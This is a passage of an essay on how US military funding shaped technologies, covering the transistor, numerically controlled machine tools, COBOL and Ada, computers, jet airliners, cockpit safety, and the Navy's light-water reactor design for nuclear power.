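Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 without a military commission. Its parent, the telephone company AT&T, wanted something better than mechanical relays and vacuum tubes. Bell's managers worried that the armed forces would classify the invention, and in June 1948 they gave senior military researchers a private demonstration, partly to find out whether they would. No secrecy order followed. According to Misa, the armed forces instead helped spread knowledge of the transistor three years later, when Bell held a symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities. The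 services paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings.

The military also decided which transistors factories learned to make. In 1956 the Signal Corps put $14 million into production lines at twelve companies for thirty types of transistor. For each type, a company had to deliver about 3,000 transistors from a line that could make that many every month. The Signal Corps believed its programmes had shortened some commercial development projects by as much as 75 per cent, but it may have overestimated its own contribution.

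Misa's case therefore does well on the first test, because the contracts named particular devices. It does less well on the third, because transistor designs went out of date within a few years, and silicon and the chip soon displaced many of the types the Signal Corps had chosen. A group of companies that knew how to manufacture semiconductors outlasted those designs. Bell's open licensing, which owed much to an antitrust suit against AT&T, also helped create that group.

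### Machine tools and the machinist's tape

David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) makes the stronger claim that the military helped choose a technology that took control away from skilled workers. The technology was numerical control, a way of automating machine tools. An engineer describes the shape of a part as a series of coordinates, and a computer works out the cutter's path between them and records it on tape. A controller at the machine reads the tape and drives the motors, so the person who decides how to cut the metal never has to touch the machine.

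General Electric and others tried a different method in the 1940s, called record-playback. A machinist cut the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on magnetic tape. The machine then made copies of the part by playing back the tape. The program came from the machinist's skill, and changing it required the machinist.

The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, such as wing panels cut from solid metal. In 1949 it gave John Parsons, a maker of helicopter rotor blades, a contract for numerical control, and he brought in the MIT laboratory where Whirlwind had begun. Few manufacturers were interested at first. According to Noble, the Air Force then began requiring numerical control in the machine tools it was stockpiling, and paid to install more than a hundred of them in its contractors' factories. It also supported APT, a programming language for describing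 parts, which needed a large computer and was of little use to a small workshop.

Noble argued that record-playback failed for social reasons. Managers wanted to move decisions from the shop floor to the office, engineers preferred mathematics to craft, and the Air Force had the money to indulge both. Critics reply that record-playback could not have done the Air Force's work. No machinist could cut some of the new parts accurately by hand, so there would have been nothing to record. A recording also preserves the machinist's mistakes, and it is hard to edit when a designer moves a hole. Noble himself showed that numerical control did not get rid of skilled workers, because companies found they still needed someone at the machine who could tell when the tape was wrong.

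Both sides have a point, because they are thinking of different kinds of parts. Record-playback was hardly an alternative for making a wing panel, but it might have been good enough for the simple brackets and shafts that most workshops made. Nobody spent comparable sums on finding out. Most claims of military influence lack evidence like the change in the Air Force's specification.

Later history suggests which features of numerical control came from military needs. Numerical control is now everywhere, but the machines small firms use did not follow the expensive design built for aircraft plants. In the 1970s Japanese manufacturers did well with simpler and cheaper machines, and once microprocessors had become cheap, machinists could enter programs at the machine. The Air Force probably made numerical control arrive years earlier, but it also gave American toolmakers a customer that cared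 too little about cost.

### COBOL and Ada

In 1959 the Pentagon brought computer makers and users together to agree on a common programming language for business, because every make of computer needed its own programs and rewriting them was expensive. They produced COBOL, which uses English-like statements. The Pentagon then said it would not buy or lease a computer without COBOL unless the maker could show that the machine did better without it. Manufacturers supplied COBOL because the government was too large a customer to lose.

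COBOL spread through banks, insurers and government offices, some of which still use it. The military's rule got it onto the machines, but businesses had their own reasons to use it, since they too had to rewrite programs when they changed computers. The military had also left the design to a committee of computer makers and users, and the language it produced suited payrolls at least as well as supply depots.

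Ada was a much more military language. In the 1970s the Pentagon found that its weapons and other equipment depended on hundreds of programming languages and dialects. It drew up detailed requirements, held a competition to design a replacement, and in the 1980s made the winner, Ada, compulsory for its software. Ada catches many errors before a program runs, and civilian programmers adopted it in aviation and railways, where an error can kill people. Most other programmers ignored it. Early Ada tools were slow and expensive, and C was already popular. The Pentagon dropped the mandate in 1997.

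Timing explains the difference between the two as much as quality does. In 1960 the Pentagon could make demands of nearly every computer company, but by the 1980s most software companies did not need it. According to *The Federal Government Role in the Development of the American Software Industry* (1995), defence support was crucial to software early on, but military needs then diverged from those of a growing commercial market.

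### Computers for everyone else

IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, shows how early commerce could replace military money as the main influence on a computer's design. It was a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs, so a growing company could buy a bigger machine without starting again. IBM funded it privately. Missiles and spacecraft were already using integrated circuits, but IBM decided against them and chose a hybrid of separate components and miniature circuits. In 1960 IBM had been the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, so its decision mattered to them. It did not ship a computer with integrated circuits until 1969.

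Expected military orders still mattered for some earlier commercial machines. IBM went ahead with its 650, the best-selling computer of the 1950s, partly because it expected the federal government to buy 50 of the 250 it hoped to sell. Those expected purchases made the product less risky. IBM eventually sold 1,800, mostly to businesses.

The microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, owed even less to the armed forces. Intel developed it in 1971 while working with a Japanese calculator company that wanted a better design. *The Microcomputer* (Kleiman, 1975), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, found that the military had not sponsored the research, been an early customer, or been a market the makers had in mind. The leading firms preferred to sell in high volume to customers who did not insist on very high reliability or chips that worked in extreme temperatures. The microprocessor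 was a commercial design, though its makers relied on a semiconductor industry that military orders had helped to build.

Personal computers followed from the microprocessor, and companies first sold them to hobbyists, often as kits. The graphical interface they later adopted came partly from military-funded research. Douglas Engelbart developed the mouse and a screen divided into separate regions in the 1960s with money from ARPA, the Air Force and NASA. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto hired people from laboratories that ARPA had funded and developed these ideas further, and Steve Jobs of Apple saw the results there in 1979. Krzyzanowski rightly describes this as public money behind private products. But the funders left the design to Engelbart, who wanted to help people think and work together, and no military requirement called for a mouse.

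The Pentagon had meanwhile lost most of its influence over chips. By 1978 the government bought only 10 per cent of American integrated circuits, and military chips had fallen behind commercial ones in performance. Manufacturers had little reason to make radiation-resistant chips, and even less to keep making them for as long as a weapon stayed in service.

In 1980 the Pentagon began a programme to develop very high-speed chips for its own systems. Intel, which supplied the processors for IBM's personal computers, refused to take part from the beginning. The Pentagon planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years, but spent nearly $900 million in ten. Contractors complained that security restrictions kept them from selling the technology to their much larger commercial markets. Weapons managers were reluctant to risk untried chips, and as of 1988 only one aircraft, a version of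 the F-111, was receiving them. Mowery judges that the programme failed to meet its objectives.

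## Did the military shape airliners and the safety of flying?

The armed forces lost most of their influence over chips within about fifteen years, but they funded American aircraft research for much longer. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, puts the industry's research spending from 1945 to 1982 at nearly $104 billion in 1972 dollars, with almost three quarters of it from the Department of Defense. The department wanted better military aircraft, but its money also did much to improve the parts of airliners, especially the engines. It had much less effect on the design of the aircraft as a whole.

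### Engines and wings

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas through a turbine that powers the compressor. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a design in the early 1930s, but the Air Ministry had so little interest that it didn't keep the patent secret. He built a prototype with private backing. In Germany, Hans von Ohain built one in a garage and then won the support of the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel, as Ruttan recounts. Once rearmament began, the military paid for nearly all further development in both countries. In 1941 Britain gave its plans to the United States, where the War Department paid General Electric to build an engine from them.

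Airlines would have been slow to pay for developing jet engines, because jets suit passenger aircraft only above about 450 miles an hour, and the best airliner of 1936 cruised at less than half that speed. Air forces, however, would burn almost any amount of fuel to fly faster than the enemy.

Such speeds also required a different wing. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form over a wing and drag rises steeply. Sweeping the wing back delays this, because the shock waves depend mainly on the component of the airflow's speed at right angles to the leading edge. With 35 degrees of sweep, that component is 82 per cent of the aircraft's speed (the cosine of 35 degrees), so at 600 miles an hour the wing behaves roughly as a straight one would at 490.

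The German engineer Adolf Busemann had presented the idea of swept wings at a conference in Rome in 1935, but American designers took little notice. In May 1945 Boeing's chief aerodynamicist reached a German research institute on the day Germany surrendered, and he soon wrote to his colleagues telling them to try swept wings on the bomber that became the B-47. Robert Jones, of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government research agency, had worked out the principle independently a couple of months earlier. American designers would probably have had the idea soon without the German papers, but the Air Force paid them to learn how to build such wings. Boeing's rivals also learned to build them, and an aviation journalist, Thomas (2022), found more than ten cabinets of the German data in the archives of Douglas, then the leading maker of airliners.

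### The 707 and the tanker

Ruttan's main example of a military spin-off in aviation is the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958 and made jet travel common. Ruttan says Boeing doubted that early sales to airlines could cover the cost of development, and that the Air Force solved the problem by ordering the KC-135, a jet tanker that refuelled bombers in flight.

In 1952, before that order came, Boeing's board put $16 million into a prototype called the Dash 80. According to Boeing, this was nearly all the profit the company had made since the war. The risk was smaller than that suggests, because most of the profit came from military aircraft and a Korean War tax would have taken much of it anyway. Boeing also needed the Air Force's agreement before it could sell airliners based on the prototype, according to its *707-320 Transport Mockup*.

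The tanker and the airliner shared the prototype's basic design, with swept wings and four engines in pods beneath them. The engines were versions of one Pratt & Whitney had developed for the B-52 bomber. The prototype's fuselage was 132 inches wide, the tanker's 144 and the airliner's 148, according to *KC-135R*, a post on an aviation forum (Lednicer, 1999). The airliner's extra four inches made room for six seats in a row, which Douglas was offering in its rival DC-8. Civilian airlines insisted on the extra width. Google Arts & Culture's *Boeing 707* credits Pan American, while other accounts credit domestic airlines.

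Boeing also had to reassure passengers after the failure of the first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet. The Comet entered service in 1952, but its makers withdrew it two years later because repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal cabin until it burst in flight. Boeing filmed a test in which two blades pierced and destroyed an ordinary pressurised fuselage, while five blades only punctured a 707 fuselage.

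Mowery writes that the tanker covered a major share of the 707's development costs. His evidence is a comparison with Douglas, which had no tanker order. By the end of 1960, Douglas had written off $298 million on the DC-8, and Boeing had written off $165 million on the 707. If the tanker accounts for the whole difference, it saved Boeing about 45 per cent of what Douglas wrote off. That estimate is probably too high, because Douglas's figure includes losses on production. The history from which Mowery took these numbers says only that the tanker may have covered some of the cost and supplied a few of the tools.

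The DC-8 is also the best evidence of what would have happened without the tanker. It looked almost identical to the 707 and entered service a year later. The tanker may have given Boeing its lead over Douglas, but passengers would soon have had much the same aircraft even if the tanker had never been built. They would have waited much longer without the bomber programs, which had paid for the engines and for most of what both companies knew about large jets.

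The work on bombers also kept engineers from working on airliners. *Eisenhower versus the Spin-off Story* (Gholz, 2011) argues that military investment in jets hurt the commercial industry as well as helped it.

### Did the 747 come from the C-5?

The World Economic Forum's *In its 50th year, this is the story of the Jumbo Jet* (2018) traces the 747 to the Air Force's request for a giant transport aircraft. Lockheed won the competition in September 1965 with the C-5, and Ruttan writes that Boeing designed the 747 from its losing entry.

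Joe Sutter, who led the 747's design team, told AirlineReporter that the military design "would have made a very lousy airliner" and that his team started afresh. The dates support him. In another interview with AirlineReporter, he said he began studying large airliners in April 1965, five months before Boeing lost the C-5 contract. Pan American signed a letter of intent that December, according to panam.digital's *The Evolving 747*. The designs also differ in where they place the wing. The C-5's is above the cabin, which keeps the cargo floor low enough for vehicles to drive in, whereas the 747's is below. Boeing's own history places the project's start after the defeat, but adds that the designers deliberately avoided C-5 hardware, except for the engines.

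The 747's hump had a commercial purpose, although the military C-5 also has a raised cockpit and a nose that opens for cargo. Pan American's chairman, Juan Trippe, expected supersonic airliners to take over the passenger routes and leave the 747 to carry freight. Boeing therefore put the cockpit upstairs to make room for a cargo door in the nose, according to Air & Space Magazine's *How the 747 Got Its Hump*. Boeing's engineers had just designed a military transport, which probably made the solution easier to see.

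The Air Force contributed far more to the 747's engines. A turbofan has a large fan at the front that pushes some of the air around the hot core instead of through it. Thrust depends on the mass of air multiplied by the speed the engine adds to it, while the energy required depends on the mass multiplied by the square of that speed. An engine that adds half as much speed to twice as much air therefore gives the same thrust for half the energy. General Electric's engine for the C-5, the TF39, sent eight pounds of air around the core for every pound that went through it. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *General Electric TF39 Turbofan* calls it the first "high-bypass" turbofan.

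Even so, the 747 first flew with a different engine. Pratt & Whitney had lost the military competition and took a new design, the JT9D, to Boeing. It became the first high-bypass engine on an airliner, as GE Aerospace acknowledges, but its early problems badly delayed the 747.

General Electric changed the TF39 considerably to make a civil engine, the CF6. The CF6 kept the principle of sending most of the air around the core, but not the TF39's proportions. The CF6 models listed in GE Aerospace's *F138/CF6-80 turbofan engines* send only 4.4 to 5.3 pounds of air around the core for each pound through it. When the Air Force began to re-engine the C-5 in 2006, it chose a military version of the CF6.

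Mowery thinks that less technology passed from military to civil aircraft after the late 1960s, as the two kinds of aircraft became less alike. A statistical study by Norsworthy found no slowdown among airframe makers between 1961 and 1985, but it counted transfers in both directions. Both can be right, because more technology was now passing from civil to military aircraft. For example, in the 1980s the Air Force bought a tanker based on the DC-10 airliner.

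Much of the improvement in airliners came after they entered service. Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley found in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* that each new airliner was cheaper to run per passenger mile than the one before. But Mowery shows that changes to an existing model could matter as much as a new one. Douglas lengthened the DC-8 to hold 251 passengers instead of 123, improved its engines and wings, and cut the cost per seat by more than half. Airlines also learned to run jet engines longer between overhauls, something the armed forces had had little reason to try.

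### Airmail, the DC-3 and the choice of metal

The most successful airliner before the jets, the Douglas DC-3 of 1936, owed more to the Post Office than to the army. From 1930 the government paid airmail carriers for the space they provided, whether or not mail filled it. It paid extra for aircraft with several engines, radios and navigational aids, which also made flying safer. In 1931 a Fokker airliner crashed and killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. The government banned the type from carrying passengers, so airlines urgently needed a replacement.

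The DC-3 cost about half as much to run as the Ford Trimotor of ten years earlier, and made up more than 86 per cent of deliveries to the main American airlines between 1936 and 1941. The army later bought thousands as the C-47. The DC-3's engines had benefited from military research, while its engine covers and much of its wing came from research by NACA, a civilian agency, though army and navy officers sat on its committee. NACA helped transform airliners on a budget that was small by Cold War standards. Its appropriations from 1915 to 1940 totalled $81 million in 1972 dollars, less than a third of what its successor, NASA, spent on aeronautics in a single year in the late 1970s.

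Regulation later helped sell new aircraft. From 1938 to 1978 the US government controlled fares on flights between states, so airlines competed by offering the newest aircraft. Airlines that flew only within California were exempt from these controls. They competed on price and were slower to buy jets.

The Fokker had a wooden wing, whereas the DC-3 was metal. The historian Eric Schatzberg argues in *Wings of wood, wings of metal* (1999) that American engineers committed to metal before they had good technical reasons to. In the 1920s metal aircraft were often heavier and more expensive than wooden ones, but engineers associated metal with science and wood with craft. The army and navy put their research money into metal, which improved, while wood received little. Schatzberg (2003) cites another historian's remark that chemists' hopes for aluminium were unjustified at first but later came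 true.

Wood was a real alternative to metal. The Lockheed Vega, one of the fastest airliners of the late 1920s, had a plywood body, and Britain's wooden Mosquito flew faster and higher than most aircraft of the Second World War. But the glues of the 1920s weakened in the damp, and wood varies from tree to tree. More research might have solved these problems sooner. Even so, it is hard to imagine a wooden 747, so military money probably sped up the change to metal more than it determined the outcome. Civilian engineers shared the military's enthusiasm for metal.

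### Who investigates a crash

Before 1926 no federal law required an American pilot to hold a licence or an airliner to pass an inspection. Aircraft makers and airlines wanted regulation because they could not build a business while passengers were afraid to fly. A presidential board had recommended keeping civil aviation separate from military aviation, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and setting traffic rules. The department also had to investigate accidents and publish their causes, but it did not release its findings on individual crashes until the outcry over Rockne's death.

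The department was still investigating accidents that its own rules or radio beacons might have caused. Congress took up the problem after a 1935 airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. A 1938 law created a separate Air Safety Board and barred the use of its reports in suits for damages, so that investigators could look for causes without deciding who should pay. The government abolished the board two years later and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated the airlines. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975.

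Military investigators reported to the service that had lost the aircraft, and secrecy could hide that service's mistakes. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued, and the Air Force refused to release the accident report, citing national security. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. When one victim's daughter found the declassified report almost fifty years later, it contained very little about the equipment but showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields meant to prevent engine fires.

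### Mistakes in the cockpit

The armed forces contributed much more to the design of cockpits and procedures. In 1935 the prototype of the B-17 bomber crashed because its crew had taken off with the tail controls locked. Army pilots responded by writing a checklist, and airlines everywhere now use checklists.

During the Second World War, B-17 pilots sometimes raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were next to each other and looked alike. He had a small rubber wheel attached to the landing gear control and a wedge to the flap control. American civil aviation rules still require airliners to have a wheel-shaped knob for the landing gear and a flap-shaped knob for the flaps.

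Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the Army Air Forces' medical laboratory, asked pilots to describe a mistake with a cockpit control that they had made or watched someone else make. In 1947 they published an analysis of 460 replies. In half of them, the pilot had used the wrong control. From left to right, the levers in a B-25 bomber worked the throttle, propellers and fuel mixture, while those in a C-47 worked the propellers, throttle and mixture. A pilot used to the B-25 who reached for the left-hand lever in a C-47 out of habit would get the propellers instead of the throttle. Fitts and Jones recommended arranging the levers in the same order in every aircraft, where an investigator might have blamed the pilot.

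This research has the strongest claim to be a military contribution to civil air safety, because the armed forces paid for it and applied it first, and its results are still part of civilian rules. Airline pilots made the same mistakes, but the Army Air Forces had trained so many pilots so quickly that it could collect hundreds of examples. Aircraft makers later also adopted safety engineering methods from missile programmes.

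### Reporting errors and training crews

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, then set up a programme for reporting such errors. Pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to receive the reports and remove the names. The FAA agreed not to penalise most unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. The US Navy had collected anonymous accounts of near-accidents since at least the 1950s. The civil system added an outside body to hold the reports and a promise of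 leniency from the regulator.

Airlines and NASA developed the training that teaches crews to work together. In December 1978 a United crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other officers saw that fuel was running low but did not press the point hard enough, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. NASA held a workshop on such crew failures in 1979, and United began a course in 1981 that taught captains to listen and junior officers to speak up. The training had to overcome habits that some captains had probably brought from the military, where many had learned to obey rank or to fly alone in fighters. The US armed forces adopted the training from the airlines later in the decade.

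Accident records cannot show which approach worked better. The US Air Force had about 44 major accidents for every 100,000 flying hours in 1947, and in recent years has usually had fewer than two. Airlines have far fewer, but they don't practise dogfights or refuel in mid-air, and the Air Force counts expensive damage even when nobody is hurt. Both records also improved as engines became more reliable, and military funding contributed a good deal to that reliability.

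## Why did American nuclear power grow out of a submarine programme?

American power companies were less demanding than the airlines, which had a large say in the aircraft that came out of military programmes. They adopted the Navy's basic reactor design, in which ordinary water both sustains the nuclear reaction and carries away the heat. Every commercial reactor in the country still worked this way in 2016 (Gillespie, Johnson et al., *Innovation Pathway Study*, 2016), and economists often cite this as an example of lock-in. The power companies did not copy the Navy's strict training and supervision until after a serious accident.

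### Why water suited a submarine

A reactor gets its heat from splitting atoms. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split and release two or three new neutrons, which may split others. The new neutrons fly off at about 10,000 miles a second, but slow ones are far more likely to cause another split, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, works well because a neutron loses much of its speed when it hits a hydrogen nucleus, which weighs about the same.

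Light water also absorbs some of the neutrons. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, too little to keep a chain reaction going in ordinary water, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium.

A pressurised-water reactor keeps its water at about 2,000 pounds per square inch, so it gets very hot without boiling. The hot water heats a separate supply, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. This avoids the need for expensive heat exchangers, but the steam is radioactive, so the turbine needs shielding.

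A diesel submarine needs air to run its engines, and its batteries soon run down under water. A reactor needs no air, but it has to fit inside the hull. Touran's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (2020) explains that neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, the moderator in the reactors that made plutonium for bombs. If a core shrank to a fifth of its size in every direction, it would take up 1/125 of the space. Alvin Weinberg and his colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested pressurised water because it allowed a smaller core and because sailors already knew how to maintain pumps and pipes.

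Captain Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's project, was in a hurry. Against Weinberg's advice, he skipped the cheap pilot model and built a full-scale prototype in Idaho while a shipyard in Connecticut built the submarine, the *Nautilus*. At one inspection he made the Idaho engineers move a coffee maker outside the mock hull, because the real submarine would not have one there. The prototype started up in March 1953, and the *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955.

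Rickover also had General Electric develop a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. At first he preferred it because it was more efficient and its pumps were silent. But its steam equipment leaked in both the land prototype and the submarine *Seawolf*, and the Navy eventually replaced *Seawolf*'s reactor with a water-cooled one.

### From Shippingport to the rush of orders

America's first large civilian nuclear plant began as a project to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When the Eisenhower administration cancelled the project, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear work, turned it into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* calls the transfer almost seamless. Rickover stayed in charge, and the plant began operating in 1957.

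Shippingport ran well but cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent plant burning fossil fuel. Its main technical contribution was a new fuel. Uranium metal failed rapidly in hot water, and Rickover's engineers found that uranium oxide, a ceramic, lasted much better. Power companies later used the oxide, enriched far less than the Navy's fuel, which has to last for years between refuellings.

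The AEC was meanwhile paying for research on several other kinds of reactor and inviting power companies to build demonstration plants. Ten New England companies chose a pressurised-water reactor, and their Yankee plant reached full power in 1961, having cost 23 per cent less than expected. General Electric built a boiling-water plant at Dresden, Illinois. This type had never been used at sea. Argonne National Laboratory had developed it as a simpler reactor for making electricity, though it drew on the Navy's work on fuel and materials.

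In 1963 General Electric offered to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price that could compete with coal. Westinghouse, which had built the reactor for the *Nautilus*, made similar offers. The two companies lost heavily on these "turnkey" plants, but the low prices persuaded other customers to order reactors without a fixed-price guarantee. By the time the first full-scale plants were running, power companies had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity, equivalent to 70 large reactors. The power companies had almost no figures on what such plants cost to build or run and, according to Ruttan, assumed that a reactor was just another way to boil water.

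### Cowan's case for lock-in

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light water reactors came to dominate largely because the US Navy adopted them early and developed them heavily, even though experts considered other designs better.

He starts from several reactor designs whose merits nobody yet knows. Engineers can calculate how a gas-cooled reactor ought to behave, but they have to build and run some to find out what breaks and what it costs to fix. They learn from each plant how to make the next one of the same kind cheaper or more reliable. Each plant also makes that design seem less risky to cautious buyers than the others, about which they have learned nothing new. A design with an early lead therefore attracts orders, and the experience from those orders extends its lead. The Navy had given light water its lead before there was a civilian market, and the industry had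 committed itself to light water by the time other designs were ready to compete.

Cowan was applying Brian Arthur's theory from *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Arthur showed that when technologies improve with use, small early events can determine which one dominates the market, instead of averaging out.

Suppose the first water-cooled reactor and the first gas-cooled reactor each cost $100 million. Every time the number built doubles, the cost of the next one falls by 10 per cent for water and 20 per cent for gas. The Navy has already built seven water reactors, so the eighth costs $73 million (100 × 0.9³). A power company will choose that over a first gas reactor at $100 million, which makes water cheaper still for the next company. Gas reactors therefore never get built, even though the 64th would have cost $26 million, compared with $53 million for the 64th water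 reactor.

### Was light water the worse design?

Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that someone who knew such figures could profit from them. In the example, the first two gas reactors would cost about $35 million more than two further water reactors, and the fourth would already be cheaper. A manufacturer that expected this could sell the first two at a loss and recover the money later. If nobody could have known that gas would improve faster, choosing water was unlucky but not an avoidable mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable mistakes of this kind are rare.

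General Electric and Westinghouse sold early plants at a loss to win a market, but these were light-water plants. General Atomic, which favoured gas cooling, won about ten orders in the early 1970s, but all of them fell through. Its one commercial-scale plant, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, ran badly and closed in 1989.

Many engineers think light water won on merit. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that it was the most economical and reliable type in the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants. Plants with other coolants had serious failures. A sodium-cooled plant at Hallam, Nebraska, closed after the cladding around its graphite ruptured. A reactor at Piqua, Ohio, cooled by an organic liquid, closed after carbon deposits built up on the fuel and jammed the control rods. The sodium-cooled Fermi plant near Detroit had a partial meltdown in 1966.

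These failures are weaker evidence than they appear, because light water had a head start. The Navy had already paid for leak-proof pumps and valves and for learning how to weld thick stainless-steel pipes. It had also tested how materials stood up to radiation in hot water. Hallam's builders had much less experience to draw on, so a comparison between Hallam and Yankee reflects that head start as well as the designs themselves. Cowan's critics and supporters can both explain why light water performed better in 1965. Settling the matter would have required building several reactors of each design, which the AEC might have done if it had been willing to wait.

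Cowan's theory depends on plants getting better or cheaper with experience, but American plants finished after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much to build as earlier ones. Gillespie and colleagues cite new safety rules, larger and more complicated designs, and inexperienced customers, since about half of the companies that bought reactors bought only one. Any learning was mainly in how the plants ran. Still, companies ordered all the existing plants before they knew about these costs, and their expectations were enough to keep light water ahead.

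Other countries used workable alternatives to light water. Britain and France began with gas-cooled reactors and Canada with heavy water, partly because these could run on natural uranium. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The American bomb programme had made enriched uranium plentiful, so American companies might well have favoured light water even without the submarine programme.

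The Navy's lead probably decided the choice of light-water reactors in the United States, but nobody has shown that the country got a worse reactor as a result. Later choices are weak evidence either way. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that when American power companies drew up requirements for new plants, their executives rejected any radical departure from light water. After decades of running light-water plants, they would have had good reason to do so whether or not the original choice was right.

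### Rickover's way of running reactors

Rickover led Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, which made it hard for either to overrule him. He personally interviewed officers who wanted to join. Recruits spent about six months in a classroom and six more operating a reactor on land before they went to sea.

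Rickover required his own engineers to understand and approve the details of a design, rather than leaving final technical decisions to contractors. The engineers remained responsible for the design after the ship sailed. His representatives in shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him, and captains had to tell him about even small problems with their reactors.

The Navy says its ships have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but outsiders can't fully check this because much of the information is secret. Two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s with everyone on board, though the Navy does not blame a reactor accident for either loss. Investigators thought the *Thresher*'s reactor had shut down after a leak, leaving the crew without enough power to surface.

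The US Navy's reactor safety record depended on Rickover's organisation and its budget, since he did not have to sell electricity at a competitive price. Military control alone did not prevent accidents. In January 1961 a small Army reactor in Idaho, the SL-1, exploded and killed its three operators. One of them had lifted the central control rod about 20 inches when the procedure called for 4, and the design allowed that single movement to set off a runaway reaction. The Soviet navy also used pressurised-water reactors and had several fatal accidents, including one aboard the submarine *K-19* in the same year.

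### One agency to promote and regulate

A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and required the AEC to license them. The agency was already responsible for developing nuclear power, so it now had to both promote and regulate the industry. Mazuzan and Walker, in *Controlling the Atom*, describe how it persistently tried to protect the public without imposing rules that would slow the industry's growth. A 1957 law also limited what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. Gillespie and colleagues report estimates that, up to 2005, this protection was worth at least as much as all the AEC's spending on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972.

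The AEC had inherited its staff and its habit of secrecy from the wartime bomb project, but agencies without military origins can have the same kind of conflict of interest. The Department of Commerce had faced much the same one over air crashes.

Rickover's influence reached the AEC through Milton Shaw, who had led the team at Shippingport and became the agency's director of reactor development in 1964. Shaw ran civilian research much as Rickover ran the naval programme, with one goal and a strict chain of command. From about 1968 he concentrated on the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015) says Shaw cut back the national laboratories' safety research because Shippingport and the naval reactors had run for a decade without serious trouble. The head of Argonne protested that his laboratory's purpose was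 "not to build submarines but to produce knowledge".

Rofer's account is an opinion article, and she worked in a reactor division at Los Alamos that closed in this reorganisation. She says that only the AEC's archives could fully explain the decision. But if she is right about Shaw's reasoning, he drew the wrong lesson from the Navy. The safety record of small reactors run by Rickover's crews was poor evidence that companies that had never owned a reactor could safely run ones many times larger. Allen, in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* (1976), drew the opposite lesson from the early years, when the AEC had backed many designs and could survive the failure of any one. She advised against putting all the effort into a single project.

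### Would the emergency cooling work?

Larger reactors brought a danger the Navy had faced only on a small scale. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, because the water is also the moderator. But the fission products in the fuel keep giving off heat, at first about 7 per cent of the reactor's full output. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel. A large pressurised-water core is also compact, producing roughly a hundred times as much heat per litre as the early British gas-cooled cores, so it heats up much faster when cooling fails.

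The AEC originally relied on distance to protect the public. Power companies wanted plants near their customers, so they pressed manufacturers to add safety systems that would allow plants on smaller sites, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*. One of these was emergency core cooling, which pumps water into the reactor after a pipe breaks. When engineers in Idaho tested it on a small model in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

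The model was crude, and a full-sized reactor might have behaved differently. The AEC issued interim rules that would keep licensing on schedule rather than taking time to find out. Opponents of new plants challenged the rules, and in January 1972 the agency opened a national hearing that lasted until the summer of 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics based near Boston, questioned the industry's witnesses at length. The most damaging evidence came from experts at the AEC's own laboratories, who testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules.

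The final rules were somewhat stricter, lowering the temperature limit for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The casing is a zirconium alloy, which Rickover's programme had developed because it absorbs few neutrons and resists corrosion. At very high temperatures it reacts with steam, producing more heat as well as hydrogen, which can explode.

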